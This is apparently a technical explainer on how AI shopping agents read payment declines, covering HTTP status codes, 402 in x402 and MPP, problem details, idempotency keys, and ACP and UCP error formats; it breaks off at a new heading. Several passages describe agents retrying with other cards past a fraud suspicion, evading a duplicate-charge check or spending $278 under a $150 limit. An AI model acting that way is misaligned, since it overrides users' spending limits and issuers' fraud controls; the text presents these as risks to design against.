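The total above the signed limit, the old expiry date, the block on foreign shops and the suspected fraud all count as permanent under this test, because somebody normally has to change or confirm something first. The $90 balance is less clear, since it may rise on payday without anyone doing anything about the grinder. But the IETF mentions a change to the user's account as an example of what a person might do before restarting a permanently refused request, so this case is probably permanent too.

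The email test would therefore allow automatic retries for only one of these six refusals, the outage. This makes it much stricter than Visa's retry rules.

Even so, a shop can't simply use one digit for temporary declines and another for permanent ones, because an HTTP status code describes the agent's request to the shop, and the payment is a separate event. Suppose the bank declines the $139 charge for lack of funds. The agent sent a valid order, and the shop's server read it, passed on the charge and returned the bank's answer. The HTTP standard doesn't settle which code the shop should send, so one developer could defend 200 because the HTTP exchange worked, and another could defend a 4xx code because the agent asked for a grinder and didn't get one.

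A shop can't change a status code after sending it. If it accepts an order, returns 200 and then cancels an hour later because of its fraud filter, it has to tell the agent or the user some other way. Email has delivery notices for reporting such late failures, but an HTTP exchange ends with the response.

A status code's scope is also too narrow. Fielding and colleagues specify that, by default, a code applies only to the request it answers. The definition of a new code can give it a wider scope, but they warn that some clients may not apply that scope consistently. Many payment refusals apply to more than one request. If card A is stolen, the refusal covers every purchase with that card. If the shop's fraud filter rejects the order, the refusal covers that order whichever card the agent uses. If the total exceeds the user's $150 limit, the refusal covers every offer above $150, at any shop.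 The agent could receive a 403 in all three cases and could not tell from the code whether to change the card, the order or the price.

### The same decline with different codes

Agentic Commerce's *Checkout*, the reference for the December 2025 version of ACP, lists two status codes that could fit a decline when an agent completes a checkout. It describes 402 as a failure of payment processing and 422 as a valid request whose payment cannot be processed, with details in the response body. An issuer's refusal fits both descriptions, so two shops could follow the reference and still return different codes for the same decline.

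The same list includes 409 for a checkout that is already completed or cancelled, which are opposite outcomes for the user. If the first attempt succeeded but its reply got lost, a 409 means that the user has already bought the grinder, and an agent that treated it as a failure and opened a new checkout could buy a second one. The agent can avoid this by retrieving the checkout and reading its status. The list doesn't include 429 or 503, the two codes whose definitions let a server specify how long to wait.

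UCP, by contrast, returns business errors with status 200 and reports them in the response body, according to *Responses and errors*, in which the shop platform Finqu explains its own implementation. Finqu handles failed checkouts this way, but uses 429 and 503, with Retry-After, for rate limits and outages. It warns that software that checks only for codes of 400 and above will miss the business errors. An agent with this fault could tell its user that the grinder was on its way when the checkout had failed.

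The HTTP code shows whether the request got through, and the body shows what happened to the order. This separation is defensible, but Finqu applies it inconsistently. It returns `validation_error` with status 200 for carts and checkouts but 400 for the product catalogue, so the agent has to read the body in both cases.

Mastercard's funding interface lets the developer choose the status code for a declined transfer. The default is 402. If the developer sets the `decline_details` parameter to true, the same decline returns a 201, the code for something newly created, along with the full transaction details, which can include the advice code. If the developer looks up the declined transaction later, the status is 200. These differences have nothing to do with the card or the bank's decision.

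| Interface | Status code for a failed payment | Where the agent finds the details |
|---|---|---|
| ACP | 402 or 422 | For 422, in the messages in the body |
| UCP, as Finqu implements it | 200 | Messages in the body |
| Mastercard funding, default setting | 402 | A later lookup of the transaction |
| Mastercard funding, with decline details | 201 | Transaction details in the body |

An agent that relied on status codes would conclude that a payment had succeeded in two of these four rows.

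### Two meanings of 402

The HTTP standard has never defined 402 "Payment Required", the code that seems the obvious choice for a decline, so companies have given it their own meanings. A page on the code's history, *402 Payment Required*, reports that Shopify uses it for a frozen shop and PubNub uses it for features that a customer has to pay for. MDN's *402 Payment Required* gives an example of a server that returns 402 for an expired card and suggests checking the date or using a different card. ACP and Mastercard also use 402 to report a failed payment attempt.

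Two newer protocols for payments by software use 402 to request a payment before the client has tried to pay. In x402, according to the explainer *HTTP 402 Payment Required*, the server sends a 402 with the amount, the asset, the destination and the payment network. The client then signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token designed to hold a steady value) and repeats the request with the signature in a header.

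The other is the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers from both companies, describes the protocol's use of HTTP in four steps. Suppose the agent wants to read a $2 test report on coffee grinders before choosing one.

1. The agent requests the report.
2. The server replies with a 402 and a challenge, a header that contains an identifier, the payment method and the encoded details of the payment, such as its amount and recipient.
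3. The agent pays, then repeats the request with proof of payment.
4. The server checks and settles the payment, then sends the report with status 200 and usually a receipt.

An agent that gets a 402 when it requests the test report should pay and request it again, provided the price is within the user's limits. But the grinder's 402 comes from an ACP checkout after a decline, so paying again may be the worst response.

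The 402 status also has both meanings in the Machine Payments Protocol, because a server that rejects a payment sends another 402 with a fresh challenge. The response body identifies the problem, for example `payment-insufficient` for an amount that is too low, `payment-expired` for an expired challenge or authorisation, or `verification-failed` for invalid proof. The server should also use Retry-After to show when the client may try again. In x402, servers also commonly answer a payment that fails verification with another 402.

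This works well when the agent paid too little or too late, but badly when the payment should not happen at all. The draft requires every 402 to include a challenge, so even a rejection comes with a new request for money, and none of the draft's standard problem types means that the agent should stop paying. The draft does recommend that clients, especially browser wallets, get the user's explicit confirmation and not respond to challenges automatically. That advice is hard to apply to an agent that pays under limits signed in advance.

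An agent could also misread the protocol's 403, which Ryan and colleagues use when the payment was valid but the server's policy denies access. Reporting "payment refused" would be wrong, and the user might need to ask for the $2 back.

An agent can distinguish the two meanings of 402 by checking for payment terms. A 402 from the Machine Payments Protocol always has a `Payment` challenge in its `WWW-Authenticate` header, and an x402 request for payment has its own structured terms. If a 402 has neither, the agent can't safely respond by paying, even though the code is named "Payment Required". If the terms are present, the agent still has to read the response body to find out whether this is the first request for payment or a new request after a rejected payment.

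### A standard container for the details

The status code alone can't carry both the reason for a decline and the next step, so these have to go in the response body. *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023) defines a standard format for this, which the Machine Payments Protocol already uses. In the paper's example, a customer with 30 in credit tries to buy something that costs 50. The server returns a 403, and the body gives the balance and links to the accounts that the customer could top up.

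The format has five standard fields, all optional. `type` is a web address or similar identifier for the kind of problem, and software must recognise the problem mainly by this field. `title` briefly summarises that kind of problem, `detail` explains the particular occurrence, `instance` identifies that occurrence, and `status` repeats the HTTP code. A designer can add other fields for each type of problem.

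If card A's issuer suspected fraud, the kitchen shop could send the following body. The last two fields are additions for this example.

```json
{
  "type": "https://kitchenshop.example/problems/suspected-fraud",
  "title": "The card issuer suspects fraud",
  "status": 402,
  "detail": "The issuer declined $139.00 for a coffee grinder.",
  "instance": "/checkouts/8841/attempts/1",
  "next_action": "confirm_then_retry",
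  "action_by": "cardholder"
}
```

`type` gives the reason, `next_action` gives the advice, and `action_by` shows who has to act first. The agent can tell from these fields, but not from the 402, that it should contact the user and not try card B yet. A shop that didn't want to reveal the suspicion could use a vaguer `type` and keep the other two fields. Nottingham and colleagues warn that error details can leak information useful to an attacker.

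The format also discourages software from extracting instructions from `detail`, which is meant for people. This matters more for an AI agent than for ordinary software, because a language model may act on any text in the reply. If `detail` contained MDN's suggestion to "use a different card", the agent might try card B even though `next_action` called for the user's confirmation.

The problem details format standardises how an error is structured, but it doesn't define types for payment declines. When the format came out, its public registry of problem types had a single entry, `about:blank`, which adds nothing to the status code. Without a shared type for suspected fraud, each shop can identify it with a different URI, and an agent that recognises one shop's URI won't recognise another's. The registry accepts only widely used types and excludes those specific to one vendor, so the industry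 would have to agree on decline types before registering them. ACP and UCP already have their own error formats, and Nottingham and colleagues advise designers to keep using existing formats in such cases.

An agent could also miss a stop instruction in one of these added fields. The standard requires software to ignore any added field it doesn't recognise, so that designers can introduce new ones without breaking old programs. If an agent's developer didn't know about `next_action`, the agent would correctly ignore it and have only a 402, an unfamiliar `type` and two sentences of English to act on.

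## Idempotency keys and payments whose outcome is unknown

Sometimes the agent sends the $139 order to the kitchen shop and the connection closes before the agent receives a status code or response body. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* distinguishes three things that may have happened: the request never arrived, the server failed partway through, or the server finished the work but its response was lost. The agent can't tell which of these happened, and in the last case the user may already have paid for a grinder.

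A human shopper unsure whether a payment went through would check the banking app or wait for a confirmation email. Software usually sends the request again, which works well if the first request never arrived but can buy the same item twice if it did.

An idempotency key makes it safe to send the request again. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up an order is idempotent, but charging a card is not. To make a charge idempotent, the client generates a unique value, usually a long random string, and sends it in a header called `Idempotency-Key`. If the same value arrives again, the server treats the request as a repeat and does not charge the card again.

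*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard for this header. Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay already use the name, while PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id` and Square puts the key in the request body. The proposal is still an IETF draft. Version 08 came out on 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027 unless the working group updates it first. According to the draft, a client that doesn't know a server's rules can't assume the server will respect the key. This applies to an agent buying from an unfamiliar shop.

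### From the first request to an expired key

What the server does with a key depends on whether it has a record of the key and whether the request has changed.

1. On the first request, the server has no record of the key, so it processes the charge normally. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves the status code and body of its reply under the key.
2. If the client repeats the same request after the first one has finished, Stripe returns the saved reply without charging the card again. It also adds a header, `Idempotent-Replayed: true`.
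3. If the client sends the same key with a changed body, such as a new total, the server returns an error. The draft recommends status 422 for this, while Stripe uses 400, according to http.dev's *Idempotency-Key*.
4. If the first request is still running, the server returns a 409, and the client should wait and then send the same request with the same key.
5. If the server has already deleted the key, it treats the repeat as a new request and charges the card again.

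The draft lets a server detect a changed request body by storing a fingerprint, such as a checksum of the whole body or of selected fields. If a shop's fingerprint left out the card, an agent that switched from card A to card B under the same key would get back the old response for card A.

Two copies of a request can also arrive almost together. According to an answer in the Google developer forum thread *Agentic commerce integration using apigeex*, the cache in Apigee, Google's software for managing APIs, takes time to become consistent and shouldn't be treated as strict protection when retries run at the same time. Both copies could be checked before the key appears in the cache, and the card could then be charged twice.

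Servers keep keys for different lengths of time. Nuvei keeps them for fifteen minutes, according to *Idempotency support*. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API, which handles most of its services. The draft lets each server choose the period but requires the server to publish it. Suppose an agent loses its connection and resends the order twenty minutes later with the original key. If the first charge succeeded, a server with Stripe's rules returns the saved approval, while one with Nuvei's charges the card a second time.

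### The grinder timeout with the same key and a new one

Suppose the bank approves the $139 charge at 14:00 and the shop's answer gets lost. The shop keeps keys for 24 hours and has no other protection against duplicates.

At 14:01 the agent resends the order with its original key, K1. The shop finds K1 in its records and returns the saved answer, which includes the order number. The user pays $139 and gets one grinder.

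If the agent instead generates a new key, K2, the shop has no record of it and processes a new order. The user pays $278 and gets two grinders. Each charge is below the $150 limit, so checking each payment separately against the limit would not stop either one.

The next table adds the other possible outcomes of the first request.

| What happened to the first request | Agent resends with K1 | Agent resends with K2 |
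|---|---|---|
| It never reached the shop | One charge, $139 | One charge, $139 |
| The bank approved it and the answer got lost | One charge, $139 | Two charges, $278 |
| The bank declined it and the answer got lost | No charge; the shop returns the saved decline | A second attempt, which the bank may approve or decline |
| It is still running | A 409, then the result of the first request | Up to two charges, $278 |

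The table assumes that the bank approves every charge it receives, except in the third row. With K1, the user never pays more than once, whatever happened to the first request, so the agent can resend without knowing the outcome, as long as the shop still has the key.

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says that the client should resend an unresolved request only within 24 hours of the original, with the same key and parameters. After that, the client should not resend it with either the old key or a new one until it has found out what happened. It can retrieve the payment record, look in Stripe's dashboard or check for webhooks, which are messages that Stripe sends to the shop's server about events such as a completed payment. If none of these settles the question, Stripe advises contacting its support staff. The shop has to take these steps, because the agent has no access to the shop's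 Stripe account. The agent can ask the shop for the order's status, and if the shop can't give it, the agent should tell the user that the payment may have gone through.

Stripe also treats the outcome of a request that returned a 500 server error as unknown, because the charge may have gone through before the error. It saves the 500 under the idempotency key, so the client gets the same error each time it resends the request with that key. Stripe may later repair the failed operation and send a webhook about the payment, but the saved 500 doesn't change. An agent that kept resending would keep getting an error for a grinder that the user had already bought. Stripe recommends that the shop put its own identifier in the payment's metadata from the start, so that it can match a late webhook to the right order.

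If the agent does send a second charge, the processor or bank may still catch it. Stripe's *Card declines* lists the code `duplicate_transaction` for a charge with the same amount and card details as a very recent one, and advises the merchant to check whether a payment already exists. This decline is unusual because it may mean that the first charge succeeded. An agent that then tried card B would get around the check and buy the second grinder. The check can also block a genuine purchase, such as an identical grinder the user wants as a gift.

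### Why a new attempt after a decline needs a new key

In version 1 of its interface, Stripe saves both successes and errors, including declines, for at least 24 hours. Suppose card A's issuer suspects fraud and declines the charge at 14:00, and the user confirms the purchase in the banking app at 14:05. If the shop then resends the charge with the same key, Stripe returns the saved decline without contacting the bank, which would probably now approve the purchase.

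The shop therefore needs a new key for the new attempt. It also needs one to retry after the user adds money to the account or after the agent has waited as long as Mastercard's advice code specified. If the shop missed the `Idempotent-Replayed` header, it could mistake the saved decline for a new one, and the agent might tell the user that the bank had refused again.

Stripe doesn't save errors that occur before it starts executing the request, such as an invalid parameter or a rate limit. Once the problem is fixed, the client can resend the request with the same key. Stripe therefore advises choosing the next step based on the specific error rather than generating a new key after every 4xx reply.

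According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, version 2 of the interface runs a failed request again when the client repeats the key, and it recognises the key for 30 days. A developer who learned from version 1 that repeating a key after a failure has no effect could set off a new attempt in version 2.

Stripe can also send the header `Stripe-Should-Retry`, set to `true` or `false`. A `false` means that the client should not retry the request. The instruction is clear and machine-readable, but it applies to one request and goes to the shop's server. The agent receives it only if the shop passes it on, and even then it doesn't rule out trying a second card or call for a report to the user.

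### The header in ACP

The December 2025 reference for ACP made the `Idempotency-Key` header optional, but a shop that received a key had to return it in its reply. The reference also listed the error type `request_not_idempotent` and let each shop choose the more specific error code. ACP did not define the error further, so an agent that received it could not tell whether to add a missing key, wait for an earlier request to finish or undo a change to the order.

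The April 2026 version of ACP is more precise. SumUp's *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), a software kit for merchants, implements this version and requires a key on most requests that change a cart or checkout or that delegate a payment. `request_not_idempotent` is no longer among its error types. Instead, it has four specific codes:

- `idempotency_key_required` means that the header is missing.
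- `idempotency_in_flight` means that a request with the same key is still running.
- `idempotency_conflict` means that the agent used the same key with different parameters.
- `duplicate_request` marks a safe duplicate with the same key.

The agent can act on the first three by adding a key, waiting, or going back to the original order. The fourth, a safe duplicate, is less clear. It is listed as an error but may mean that the purchase has already succeeded, so an agent that receives it should look up the order before reporting a failure to the user.

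OpenAI's own rules are stricter than the December reference. According to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, ChatGPT includes a key in every call to a merchant, and the merchant must enforce idempotency. Before launch, OpenAI has merchants repeat the calls that create and complete a checkout. A call repeated unchanged must return the same result, and one repeated with changes must return `idempotency_conflict` with status 409. The IETF draft uses 409 for a request that is still running, so an agent that followed the draft and ignored the error code would wait and resend a changed order that the merchant will never accept.

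ACP's developers are still discussing how long a shop should keep idempotency keys. xpay's *ACP*, a page from a company that contributes to the protocol, reports an open issue asking for guidance on this and says a Stripe member of ACP's steering committee has signalled willingness to sponsor it. Until the developers settle this, an agent can't tell from ACP alone whether an hour-old key still prevents a duplicate charge.

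When an agent has waited a long time without a response, it is safer to retrieve the checkout session first, because doing so changes nothing and can be repeated. A status of `completed` means the order went through. If the status is `in_progress`, the agent should probably wait. If it is `ready_for_payment`, the agent can probably resend the order with the original idempotency key.

### Certain failures and uncertain ones

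Most replies about a failed payment don't show whether it definitely failed or only may have failed. Basis Theory, a company that stores card details and issues payment credentials to agents, distinguishes the two and ties the distinction to the user's budget. The user sets an allowance, and Basis Theory reserves part of it each time the agent requests a credential. Basis Theory's *Errors and Recovery* explains what happens next, and the table applies its rules to a $150 allowance and a $139 request.

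| Result of the request | Reply | Allowance left | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider refused to issue a credential | 422 | $150 | Fix the cause, then use a new key for a new attempt |
| The request is still running | 409 with a code ending in `_IN_PROGRESS` | $11, with $139 reserved | Wait and repeat the request with the same key |
| The provider may have issued a credential | 409 `CREDENTIAL_OUTCOME_UNKNOWN` | $11 | Do not retry |

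Basis Theory calls the refusal in the first row a conclusive failure. It releases the reserved $139 only when it can prove that no credential exists, and otherwise counts the money as spent. If a process disappears in the middle of a request, the $139 stays reserved until the first operation on the allowance after five minutes have passed, which converts it to spent.

This rule can inconvenience the user even though no money has left the bank. With $11 of the allowance left, the agent can't buy the grinder until somebody creates a new allowance. But it would be riskier for Basis Theory to release the $139, because the agent could then spend $278 under a $150 limit if the lost credential was later used at a shop.

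Reusing the key also helps less here than at Stripe. If Basis Theory issues a credential but its reply gets lost, the agent can repeat the request with the same key. Basis Theory won't issue a second credential, so the rest of the allowance is protected, but it can't return the first one either, because it never stores credentials that someone could spend. Its keys never expire, so this protection doesn't end after a day.

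An ordinary decline at the shop also counts against the allowance. Basis Theory doesn't see the bank's answer, and it counts the amount as spent once it issues the credential, even if nobody uses it. After one declined purchase, a $150 allowance can't fund a second credential for $139. This unintentionally limits attempts, but only loosely if the allowance is large. A $500 allowance would fund three credentials for the grinder.

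### Counting attempts at one purchase

An idempotency key stops a server from carrying out the same attempt twice, but it doesn't stop an agent from making another attempt. If the agent generates a new key for each try, each request looks like a new purchase. If the 27 requests in the earlier example each had a different key, the server couldn't tell from the keys alone whether they came from one buyer or 27.

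An agent can do this without trying to get around a limit. Stripe's software kits can generate keys automatically, but Stripe tells developers to store the key and supply it again if a program retries in a separate call or after a restart. If a language model's payment tool creates a new key on every call, a model that gets no answer and calls the tool again starts a new charge. HackerNoon's *The Idempotency Paradox* describes a similar case, in which an agent retries with a slightly different request in case its first request had a wrong parameter.

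HackerNoon proposes that the payment system ignore the agent's random key and calculate its own from the user, the merchant, the amount and other details of the purchase. Two requests for the same shoes would have the same key, so the system would catch simple duplicates. But if a higher delivery price raised the total from $139 to $144, the key would change and the system would treat the order as new. The system could also mistake a second grinder, bought as a gift, for a duplicate.

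A separate purchase identifier would avoid both problems. The agent would send the same identifier with every attempt to buy this grinder, along with an idempotency key that changes only for a new attempt. The identifier would stay the same even if the amount or card changed. A second grinder bought on purpose would get its own identifier.

| Request | Idempotency key | Purchase identifier | Attempts so far |
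|---|---|---|---|
| Card A, no answer | K1 | grinder-8841 | 1 |
| Card A again; the shop returns a decline | K1 | grinder-8841 | 1 |
| Card A, after the user confirms the purchase | K2 | grinder-8841 | 2 |
| Card B | K3 | grinder-8841 | 3 |

The server received four requests but only three attempts, because two of the requests had the same key. It can count attempts by counting the different keys under one purchase identifier. A shop that allowed three attempts per purchase could then refuse a fourth, whichever card the agent used, and a request resent after a lost response wouldn't count towards the limit. The card networks can't apply such a limit under their current rules because they count attempts on each credential separately.

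Stripe suggests deriving the idempotency key from an ID such as a shopping cart's, which protects against a double click on the "buy" button. If the shop used only that ID, it would keep getting the old decline back after the user had fixed the problem. It could add an attempt number, so that `cart-8841-1` becomes `cart-8841-2`, and then count the keys that start with `cart-8841`. Such keys are easy to guess, and Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses one may be able to fetch another client's saved reply. They recommend that the server combine the key with information about the client that only the server has.

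ACP's checkout session ID comes closest to a purchase identifier. It stays the same when the agent changes the delivery option or pays with another card, and the final order includes it. In SumUp's example of a delegated payment, the permission to charge the card specifies the session, the merchant and a maximum amount. A shop could count the attempts to complete each session and stop accepting them after the third.

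However, the count would restart whenever the agent opened a new session or moved to another shop. A limit on the whole errand needs an identifier that the agent can't replace, issued by a party that sees every attempt. The user's wallet could issue it, since it releases the credential each time. If every shop received the same identifier, the shops could link the user's visits, so the wallet could give each shop a different one and keep the total itself.

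## Error messages in the ACP and UCP checkout protocols

An agent that buys through ACP or UCP can usually learn of a declined payment from the body of the shop's reply. In both protocols, each checkout has a `messages` list for the shop's errors and ordinary notices. UCP also gives every error a field for the recommended next step, which the December 2025 reference for ACP lacks.

### ACP's six codes

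An ACP error message has five fields, according to OpenAI's specification for merchants:

- `type` is always `error`.
- `code` is one of six values.
- `param` is an optional path to the part of the checkout that has the problem, such as `$.line_items[1]` for the second item.
- `content_type` shows whether the text is plain or formatted with Markdown.
- `content` is the text itself.

WooCommerce, a shop platform that supports ACP, includes a short explanation of each code in its software. WP Kama's *ErrorCode{}* reproduces these explanations. The last column shows the step each code seems to imply.

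| Code | Meaning | Implied next step |
|---|---|---|
| `missing` | A required field is missing | Fill it in |
| `invalid` | A field has an invalid value | Correct it |
| `out_of_stock` | The product is out of stock | Choose another product |
| `payment_declined` | The payment was declined | None |
| `requires_sign_in` | The user has to sign in | Ask the user to sign in |
| `requires_3ds` | The payment needs 3-D Secure | Ask the user to confirm the purchase |

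`payment_declined` is the only code that doesn't imply a next step. The shop could send it for the $90 balance, the block on foreign shops or the suspected thief, and the agent could tell them apart only by the text in `content`. OpenAI intends that text for the customer, so it may be as vague as "Your card was declined."

`requires_3ds` is more useful because an agent that receives it knows the user has to confirm the purchase. If card A's issuer suspects fraud but would accept a confirmation, the shop should send `requires_3ds` instead of `payment_declined`. The agent wouldn't learn the reason, but it would know to contact the user.

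The `param` field can't show whether a decline covers one card or the whole order, because it points to a part of the checkout session, and the session in the December reference includes the payment provider but not the card. None of the five session statuses in Agentic Commerce means that a payment failed. If the shop returns the session to `ready_for_payment` after a decline, the agent may take that as permission to pay again.

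### ACP in newer software

The April 2026 version of ACP gives agents more detail about some failures. SumUp's software kit for that version includes `processing_error` for a payment gateway or network failure, and `invalid_card` for a card that fails a basic check, such as an expiry date check. A shop can also attach a waiting time to an error. These additions let an agent recognise a temporary fault or wrong data without relying on the error's text.

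These errors concern the whole request and are separate from the checkout's `messages` list. No code in the kit's shared list covers an issuer's decline, and the shared error format has no field for severity or for who should resolve the problem.

WooCommerce 10.9.4 builds an ACP error message from a code, a text and an optional path, according to WP Kama's *MessageError{}*. A shop running this code can't add a severity or a waiting time to the message, even if the newest version of ACP allows them.

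Some agents reach merchants through a payment company. Adyen's *AI agent API integration with ACP* (2026) describes a service in which the agent communicates only with Adyen, which communicates with the merchant. When the agent completes a checkout, Adyen checks the payment token, may ask the merchant for a risk check, and then requests authorisation. After a decline, the agent gets a reply with HTTP status 200 and no order, and has to look in `messages` for the details.

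Each Adyen token works once, at one merchant, up to a maximum amount. A retry or fallback would probably need a new token, which would let the service that stores the user's cards detect repeated attempts. Adyen also tells agents to cancel the session when they can't proceed, so that the merchant can release any reserved stock, but agents have to decide for themselves whether they can proceed.

### UCP's checkout states

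In UCP, the "platform" is the agent or app that places the order, and the "business" is the shop. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* defines six states that the platform uses to follow the checkout.

| State | Meaning | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Information is missing or a problem remains | Reads the messages and updates the checkout |
| `requires_escalation` | The shop needs the buyer, or information that its API can't collect | Fixes what it can, then hands off to the buyer |
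| `ready_for_complete` | The shop has everything it needs | Completes the checkout |
| `complete_in_progress` | The shop is processing the order | Waits |
| `completed` | The shop has placed the order | Nothing more |
| `canceled` | The checkout is invalid or has expired | Starts a new checkout if needed |

UCP, like ACP, has no state for a failed payment. In its state diagram, `complete_in_progress` leads to `completed`, and any state can lead to `canceled`, but no arrow leads from `complete_in_progress` back to an earlier state. Shops therefore have to work out which state a checkout should move to when the bank declines the charge.

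In one of the specification's examples, a buyer claims a discount for holders of a store card but pays with a different card, so the shop refuses to complete the order. It returns an error and leaves the checkout in `ready_for_complete`. If a shop did the same after a decline, the agent would receive a payment error and a status that allows it to complete the checkout.

### Four severities, none of which means stop

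Every UCP error has a `severity` field. This field specified who resolves the error in the January 2026 version of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* (2026), but it specifies the recommended action in the later text.

| Severity | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| `recoverable` | The platform can fix the problem through the API | Change the checkout and retry |
| `requires_buyer_input` | The shop needs information that its API can't accept | Hand off to the buyer |
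| `requires_buyer_review` | The buyer has to review and authorise the order | Hand off to the buyer |
| `unrecoverable` | There is no checkout to act on | Retry with a new checkout or new inputs, or hand off |

Card declines need separate fields for the reason and the action, and UCP provides them as a code and a severity. The severity also shows who should act in three of the four cases.

However, `unrecoverable` describes only the checkout session, not the purchase. The specification's example is a shop that can't open a checkout because every item is out of stock. The agent may then try again with other items, which makes sense if the shop has run out of one grinder but has another for $145. The same rule lets the agent open a new checkout and try card B after a refused payment. None of the four values lets the shop rule out further attempts.

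### The error-processing algorithm

UCP also publishes an example algorithm for handling errors when a checkout is `incomplete` or `requires_escalation`. It works as follows:

1. Select the messages whose type is `error`, leaving out warnings and information.
2. Sort them into four groups by severity.
3. If any error is `unrecoverable`, retry with a new checkout or new inputs, or hand off to the buyer. Ignore the remaining groups.
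4. Otherwise, if any error is `recoverable`, try to fix each one, update the checkout and start again with the shop's new reply.
5. If only buyer errors remain and the shop needs input, hand off the checkout as incomplete.
6. If the shop needs only a review, hand off the checkout as ready for the buyer's final review.

The specification illustrates this with an order that has a badly formatted phone number, no delivery window and a total above $500. The agent corrects the phone number first, so the buyer doesn't have to deal with a problem that software can fix. It then hands the checkout to the buyer, who chooses a delivery time and approves the amount.

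The algorithm handles recoverable errors first, which can cause trouble when the recoverable error is a declined card. Suppose the kitchen shop returns a recoverable decline for card A and an error that requires the buyer's review. The agent could try card B before telling the user about either problem.

Step 4 also has no limit on how often it runs. If every card gets a recoverable decline, an agent that treats changing the card as the fix will try every card in the wallet. A limit would prevent the 27 requests in the earlier example, though it would add little for phone numbers, which usually need only one correction.

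A July 2026 draft of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* says that while a checkout is in `complete_in_progress`, the platform must not start a new request to complete it, with a narrow exception for recovering a lost response. The platform may keep checking the status but must stop when the checkout expires. These rules reduce the risk of placing a duplicate order while the shop is still processing the first one. They don't apply once the shop has reported a decline and returned the checkout to an earlier state.

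The draft also introduces Actions, which are outstanding tasks such as proving that the buyer is a student. It extends `recoverable` to cover carrying out an Action as well as changing the checkout, but keeps the same four severities.

### Handing the checkout to the buyer

A handoff passes an unfinished checkout from the agent to the buyer. The shop supplies a link, `continue_url`, that opens the checkout on the shop's website, ideally with the items and address still in place. When the state is `requires_escalation`, the shop must supply the link and the platform must use it. In other unfinished states, the shop should supply the link and the platform may use it.

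Shopify uses handoff for ordinary purchases as well as for errors. According to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, an agent can create and manage a checkout, then send the buyer to the merchant's storefront to complete the purchase.

Handoff is the closest UCP comes to an instruction to involve the user, but it doesn't include an explanation of what went wrong. The example algorithm describes the checkout to the buyer as either needing more input or ready for final review, and neither description mentions a declined payment. The agent has to add that information from the error's code or text. Otherwise, the user may open the link, enter card A and get the same refusal.

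A shop that wanted the user involved after a decline could mark the error `requires_buyer_review`. This would suit a purchase that the bank finds suspicious but the user can confirm. It would be less useful for a stolen card, since the user's approval wouldn't make the card work. This marking also covers only the current checkout, so the agent could still open a new one or go to another shop.

### Google's four payment errors

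UCP's core specification lists five standard errors. Only `payment_failed` concerns a failed payment in general, and its description is "Payment processing failed". Google has a longer list for merchants that sell through its services, with four codes for payment problems.

| Code | Google's definition | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| `payment_declined` | The issuer or bank declined, for example because of insufficient funds, suspected fraud or a card problem | Depends on the reason |
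| `payment_failed` | A technical fault prevented the bank from reaching a decision | Check the outcome, then repeat the charge |
| `payment_ineligible` | The shop doesn't accept the chosen payment method | Use a different method |
| `rejected_for_fraud` | The order was rejected because of suspected fraud | Depends on what caused the suspicion |

`payment_ineligible` is the easiest to act on. If the kitchen shop doesn't take American Express, retrying the same card is pointless, but a Visa card may work. The agent still needs to know whether the user would accept switching cards.

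`payment_declined` is much broader. It covers both Visa's code 51, insufficient funds, and code 59, suspected fraud, although the user should respond to them differently. In its example, Google marks the error `recoverable` and suggests trying another payment method or contacting the bank. A user who is short of funds can reasonably switch to another card. But if the bank suspects fraud, switching cards would avoid the problem rather than resolve it, as confirming the purchase with the bank would.

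The path in Google's example, `$.payment.instruments[0]`, points to the first payment method in the checkout, so the agent can tell that card A was declined. ACP's December reference has no equivalent.

The path is less helpful for fraud. Google's *错误代码*, the Chinese edition of the same guide, includes a `rejected_for_fraud` example with the same path and the same suggestion to try a different payment method. The example is marked `recoverable`, but Google defines the code as a rejection of the order, not the card. If the shop's filter flagged the delivery address or the agent's network address, card B would probably fail too.

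A merchant might still defend suggesting another card, because fraud filters often reject real customers and some of them succeed with a different card. But the suggestion relies on the customer being honest, which the shop can judge better than the agent can. A shop that wants to stop the order has to depart from Google's example.

### Two meanings of `payment_failed`

Google defines `payment_failed` more narrowly than the core specification does. An April 2026 copy of Google's guide describes it as a general error, but Google later limited it to technical faults such as network errors and gateway timeouts. The core specification still describes it in only three words.

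A shop that follows the core specification and has no other payment code would probably send `payment_failed` when an issuer declines a stolen card. An agent that applies Google's definition would conclude that the issuer never made a decision, and might try the same card again. Both networks forbid that after a stolen-card code.

Google's narrower definition is an improvement because it separates temporary faults from declines, which call for different responses. However, the bank may have approved or declined the payment even if the gateway timed out, so the agent should still check the checkout's state or resend the request with the original idempotency key before attempting a new charge.

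The core specification doesn't recommend either of these for `payment_failed`. It advises shops to mark all five standard errors `recoverable` so that platforms can offer suitable help, such as a change of payment method.

### The case for leaving the choice to the buyer

The advice to "try a different payment method" makes more sense if a person receives it. Unless the platform and shop support the AP2 extension, the Universal Commerce Protocol allows an agent to fill the cart and select an address, but the agent must then pass the checkout to a trusted interface where the user reviews the details and places the order. The person who reads the error message is therefore normally the one who owns the cards.

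Google's definition of `recoverable` rests on the same assumption. In Google's Chinese guide, it means that the merchant lets the platform prompt the buyer to correct the problem. Other companies also write these errors for people. On 28 August 2026, commercetools (2026), which makes software for online shops, announced that it now converts UCP errors into messages that shoppers can understand and use to resolve them.

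ACP began with the same arrangement. Under OpenAI's specification, ChatGPT completes the checkout after the customer clicks "Buy", and the messages are meant for the customer. When a person reads them, a single `payment_declined` code works about as well as "card declined" on any other website.

A stop value would also cause problems for human buyers. If the shop ended the checkout after one decline, a buyer who had forgotten the spending limit on one card couldn't switch to another, and the shop would lose a sale that both sides wanted. UCP's designers would therefore have had little reason to include a stop value if they expected a buyer to make every payment decision.

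### When the buyer is away

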